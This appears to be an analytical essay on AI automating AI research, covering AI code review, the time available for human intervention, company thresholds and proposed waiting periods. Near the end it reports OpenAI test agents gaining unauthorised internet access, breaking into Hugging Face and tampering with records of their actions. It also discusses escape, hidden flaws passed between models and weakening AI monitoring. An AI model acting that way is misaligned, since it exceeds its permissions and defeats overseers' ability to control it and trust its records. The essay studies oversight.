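Competition makes this erosion of review more likely. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mainly change which company led. If the leading companies think this way, each has a reason to cut its reviews a little when it believes the others are cutting theirs.

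The reply shows that people might not notice the end of review, but it is a weaker argument that they couldn't. Anthropic announced the change to Claude Code and published the rise from 1% to 26%, so anyone following those figures could see that supervision was getting lighter. Gradual change can also be quick. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, AI would be doing half of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision by about January 2027.

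Outsiders would learn more if companies also measured the quality of their reviews. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. They also suggest counting the errors that got through in past work, though they expect this to take the most effort. A company could also test its reviewers by putting known, harmless errors into a sample of changes and counting how many they find. If reviewers used to find eight out of ten and now find three, review has failed, even if they still approve every change on time.

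Governments would then have to decide how to respond to such evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest making further development conditional on robust monitoring, or limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

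A limit on how often a company may start using a new generation of AI would probably be harder to satisfy with empty approvals than a rule about individual changes. Training a new generation takes a lot of compute, and Wheatley quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls compute one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify. But the limit would do little about improvements that need hardly any training. OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that the limit would have to cover all of a company's models.

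### Whether AI can do the reviewing

AI reviewers offer a way out of the dilemma, because a company can run more of them whenever it produces more code. The February 2026 essay *the final bottleneck* describes software developers as having to choose between limiting incoming code and giving in to machine review. Some projects have limited incoming code, such as the open-source project Pi, which automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors. AI companies have mostly chosen machine review, while keeping people involved.

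At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, which makes the result more impressive. But the test left out the bugs that people had caught, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer would do alone.

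Catching a third of the serious bugs that people miss would not offset an eightfold rise in output. If new code contained bugs at the old rate, and people managed to review all of it as well as before, eight times as many serious bugs would get past them. After the AI reviewer caught a third of those, there would still be more than five times as many incidents. To keep the number of incidents constant, it would have to catch seven out of eight. Better code would also reduce incidents, and Anthropic expects Claude's code to become better than its engineers' within a year.

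*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) gives a fuller account of automated review at OpenAI, where an AI reviewer also checks every change. The reviewer can search the company's whole codebase and run programs, so it finds more serious problems, with fewer false alarms, than a model that sees only the proposed change. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code. OpenAI has also had fewer bugs to fix after changes go in.

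Checking code can take much less compute than writing it. An agent may have to try many approaches to produce a correct change, while a reviewer needs only one good reason to reject it. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer could catch a large share of the known serious problems with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code. If this continues to hold, the amount of code is no longer much of an obstacle, since a company could reserve a modest share of its inference compute for review and expand review as it produces more code.

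Human attention can still be an obstacle, because somebody has to deal with the reviewer's warnings. OpenAI deliberately lets its reviewer miss some problems to avoid false alarms, since engineers ignore a tool that bothers them too often. In the rule that Trębacz and colleagues use, the value of a comment is

chance it is right × harm avoided − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

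Suppose a reviewer's comment about a possible bug has a 30% chance of being right, takes half an hour to check, and wastes another hour if it is wrong. If the bug would take ten hours to repair, the comment saves an average of 3 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.8 hours, so the reviewer should make it. If the repair would take two hours, the comment loses an average of 0.6 hours, so the reviewer should not. In automated AI research, one mistake in training could do enormous harm, so the reviewer should report even unlikely problems. People would then have a long list of warnings to check, unless another AI checked them.

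Showing that the AI reviewer deserves trust is harder. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so the writing agent and the reviewer may have the same blind spots. When the reviewer was given less compute, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues found that authors act on 46% of its comments on code that Codex wrote alone, and on 53% of its comments on human-written code. They conclude that oversight has not meaningfully weakened so far, but say that no clean, direct measurement exists.

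The test of the AI reviewer also depends on human review, because it includes only problems that people had already found. If the reviewer reports something new, someone still has to check it. As people review less, they will find fewer new problems to test the reviewer with, and the old ones may become less like the mistakes that newer systems make.

Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening.

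With AI reviewers, staff could thoroughly test each new version of the reviewer and rely on it until the next one arrives, instead of reading 800 changes a day. Their work would then grow with the number of new versions rather than the amount of code. Two weeks of testing is a minor delay if a new model arrives every three months, but if one arrives every three weeks, testing takes up most of the time between models, and the company again has to choose between waiting and skipping the check.

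It could avoid this choice by keeping an older reviewer that people had already tested, but then a weaker model would have to evaluate a stronger one's work. Anthropic gave this problem to a team of Claude agents, whose solution worked well in small experiments but did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

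## When the window opens and when it closes

If AI research starts to outrun the people checking it, somebody may still be able to step in, but only for as long as the actionable window lasts. The growth model behind the 17-month illustration gives a rough idea of how long that is. In the model, software quality becomes infinite after 19 months, and the time left before that point is always 19 months divided by the pace multiple. When the pace has doubled, nine and a half months remain. When it has risen tenfold, 1.9 months remain. The time between two pace multiples, in months, is therefore

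19 × (1/first − 1/second)

Suppose that intervention stops working once progress is ten times as fast as at the start. An alarm that comes when progress is twice as fast as at the start then leaves 7.6 months to act. At three times the starting pace, it leaves 4.4 months, at five times 1.9 months, and at 6.7 times four weeks. A late alarm can therefore leave only weeks to act, even if the explosion is not especially fast.

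| Pace when the alarm sounds | Window closes at 5 times | Window closes at 10 times | Window closes at the model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8.9 months | 10.8 months | 12.7 months |
| 2 times | 5.7 months | 7.6 months | 9.5 months |
| 3 times | 2.5 months | 4.4 months | 6.3 months |
| 5 times | none | 1.9 months | 3.8 months |

Sounding the alarm earlier lengthens the window more than closing it later does. Sounding the alarm at twice the starting pace instead of five times adds 5.7 months. Being able to intervene up to the model's limit, instead of only up to ten times the starting pace, adds 1.9 months. If full automation immediately makes research eight times as fast, all these times are one-eighth as long, so 7.6 months becomes about four weeks.

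Most measurements delay the alarm because they average progress over a period. In the illustration, average progress over the previous twelve months reaches double the starting pace only when the actual pace is already four times the starting pace. Someone who waits for that average to double has 2.8 months left instead of 7.6.

The illustration starts at full automation, when software supplies all the research labour, so it cannot be used to calculate how much time is left today. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but this does not put the company nine and a half months along the curve with 7.6 months to go. People still do much of the research there, so the pace could take longer to rise further, or stop rising.

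### Which sign opens the window

Full automation may be hard to recognise when it happens, so it may not be a clear sign. Anthropic's models have already reached the top of the scale on most of the tests the company used to measure how well they work alone. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff in its February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Full automation is also a late sign, leaving only two months in the fast version of the illustration.

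A measured change of pace can come much earlier, but people can disagree about its size and cause. Companies try to deal with this by choosing a threshold in advance. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the automated research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubled pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate.

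The baseline for the doubled pace is strict, because Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it ever made without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold also applies if Anthropic expects the doubling, so the company does not have to wait for a full year of fast progress.

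OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks put the line in different places. In April, OpenAI set its highest level for AI self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the illustration, if the starting pace is that of 2024, progress becomes five times as fast less than two months before it becomes ten times as fast, so a company that waited several months to confirm the fivefold speed-up would be past the tenfold one. Google DeepMind's September framework had one alert level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost.

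### A threshold that may have been crossed

Anthropic's threshold had its first real test in 2026. In its August risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, the company said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company thought in the private version that its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but it did not rule out a higher figure.

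METR reviewed the section on automated research and published its conclusions on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", since one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Even so, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

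There is no practical difference between 1.97 and 2. The disagreement matters because it took so long to reach the public. METR's review came out 113 days after the date it concerned, about half the 7.6 months left in the illustration after an alarm at twice the starting pace.

The company's position then changed several times within about two weeks, according to Zinner's review of the documents for its planned share sale. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra argued from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment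 uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and Anthropic had redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Outsiders know that the company expects a doubling, but they don't know how large it expects the acceleration to be or when it expects it to happen.

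The early warning also didn't require Anthropic to slow down. At this threshold, the policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, and doing more research on security and alignment. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Reaching the threshold may have opened the window, but the news came in a stock-market filing and the main immediate effect was inside the company.

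### What would close it

The moment when intervention stops working depends on what people are trying to prevent. Chan and colleagues describe three dangers that would each close the window at a different time: the loss of meaningful oversight, AI systems that nobody can recall, and a lead so large that nobody can restrain whoever holds it.

The window could close first because people can no longer oversee the work. Suppose they need a month to evaluate each doubling of software quality. In the illustration, doublings take less than a month once the pace of progress reaches about 4.5 times its starting level, so an alarm at twice the starting pace leaves a little over five months. If each evaluation takes three months, people fall behind at 1.5 times the starting pace, before the alarm sounds. This loss of oversight is partly reversible, since a company that still controls its systems can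 stop and catch up. It becomes permanent if AI systems have already passed hidden flaws to their successors, or if nobody left at the company understands the work well enough to find those flaws.

Whether a developer can recall a system depends on what the system can do and where it is running, so it isn't tied to a particular pace of progress. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. More capable agents might keep running outside their developer's computers and be very hard to remove. If a model can do this as soon as its training ends, even an alarm set at 1.5 times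 the starting pace of research could come too late.

A company can get too far ahead for outsiders to control even if its lead in calendar time never changes. If two companies are on the same 17-month curve, one three months behind the other, the leader's software is about one and a half times as good as its rival's three months after the leader starts. By the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, its software is about eleven times as good. If a fivefold advantage were enough to escape outside control, the window would close about six months after an alarm set to go off at twice the starting pace. With a rival six months behind, it would close two and a half months after the alarm. The fivefold figure is arbitrary, but whatever the figure, this window closes sooner the further ahead the leader starts. Leaks, theft or shared research would keep it open longer. A government that fears a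 rival's lead might act before the lead is decisive, possibly by force.

A single figure for "the window" therefore depends on an unstated choice about which loss matters. It may be too late to address hidden flaws in AI systems when there are still months left to prevent a military monopoly.

### The view that the window is already open

Some researchers would disagree that people must wait for an alarm late in the process. Partial automation comes before full automation, companies publish figures about it, and anyone who takes those figures seriously can act now. A scientist at a leading AI company complained to interviewers in 2025 that people think self-improvement isn't happening today and that somebody will suddenly get it working. "To me, it seems much more gradual," the scientist said.

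On this view the window could last for years. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. If full automation arrived around then and the illustration's 17 months followed, the window would last about three years from METR's November 2026 findings, counting those as the first sign. AI might also overtake people in narrow fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give further warnings. But Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

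The main reply is that early signs are too ambiguous to make anybody act, and interviews with AI researchers support it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025, with the 25 researchers who agreed out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

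Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, so a government that asked both groups about the same evidence could easily get opposite answers.

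They also disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One former company researcher explained the difficulty with timing: a limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be "useless when you actually need them". A forecaster pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people care about. A scientist at a leading company expected that AI might pass any threshold chosen now and that it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Almost all of the researchers favoured greater transparency. That may be hard to get if companies keep their best research models to themselves, as half of the 20 researchers with a clear opinion on the matter expected. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25.)

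One proposed sign, AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive, has arguably appeared since a researcher at a nonprofit suggested watching for it. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is about that high, but other estimates are much lower, so people who agree on a sign in advance can still disagree about whether it has arrived. There is still no agreement that a runaway process has started.

The interviews don't show how common any of these opinions is. Field and colleagues did not choose the researchers at random, and people willing to spend an hour on this subject are probably more concerned about it than those who declined. The interviews also predate almost all the measurements of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

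The optimists are right that there is already enough evidence to justify some interventions. Requiring companies to report their pace of progress to a government is a small burden, and would be worthwhile even if the doubling at Anthropic proved to be a one-off gain. Forcing every leading company to stop its research would be a much larger burden, and METR's estimate, which could plausibly be as low as 1.3, is a weak basis for it. So the window for reporting rules opened some time ago and may last for years, while the window for an emergency halt may not have opened yet and could be short. With good reporting, the alarm for a halt would come earlier, which is the most effective way to lengthen that second window.

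### What a waiting period would do

Governments could also slow recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause in AI development but proposes laws that include a speed limit on this process. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future leading models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

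If a company needs 90 days to train each new generation of AI and immediately uses it to develop the next, it produces about four generations a year. Waiting 60 days before using each generation cuts that to about two and a half, and waiting 90 days cuts it to two. If training takes only 30 days, the company produces about twelve generations a year with no wait, four with a 60-day wait, and three with a 90-day wait. Even if training were instant, it could produce at most about six a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

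These figures overstate the effect, because research would continue with the previous model during the wait. The growth equation can account for this if we assume the AI workforce is always 60 days out of date. The table shows how long software then takes to become several hundred times as good, the level it reaches by the end of the 17-month illustration.

| Rule | Starting at today's pace | Starting at eight times today's pace |
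|---|---|---|
| No wait | 17 months | 2 months |
| 60-day wait, research continues with the older system | 28 months | 9 months |
| 60-day wait, research stops at every doubling | 35 months | 20 months |

The wait slows fast progress much more than slow progress. At the start of the slower case, software improves by only about a third in 60 days, so the older system is nearly as good as the new one. At ten times that pace, software becomes about twenty times as good in 60 days, and a company limited to the older system loses nearly all the benefit of its latest work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

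The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model that gives much smaller delays than the table. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence. The delays are presumably smaller partly because this model starts before full automation, when having an older AI system matters less because people still do some of the work. The table also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it gives AI labour, and therefore the wait, a larger effect.

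In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock point out that a 126-day delay is far shorter than that. Lifland supports the delay but wants a longer one, and the AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research.

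Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait on its own models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate and assumes, optimistically, that six more generations would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would total twelve weeks. Gould and Bostock calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That is still far better than postponing a single main training run by six weeks while research continues, which Lifland expects to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

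The wording of the rule matters as much as the number of days. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) closes this loophole by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. The wait would begin when the company sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact version. Until it ended, staff could test that version for safety and continue training it, but not use it for anything else. The wait would initially be 10 days and could rise to 90 as dangerous behaviour became harder to find in short tests. The proposal would not cover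 a better scaffold around a model that had already completed its wait.

A wait would also guarantee some time to act, which no forecast can do. If testers find something alarming on the fortieth day of a 60-day wait, a government has at least 20 days before the model can legally help to build its successor, however fast research is going. But the wait would not prevent someone from stealing the model during those days, or the model from breaking out of its test environment.
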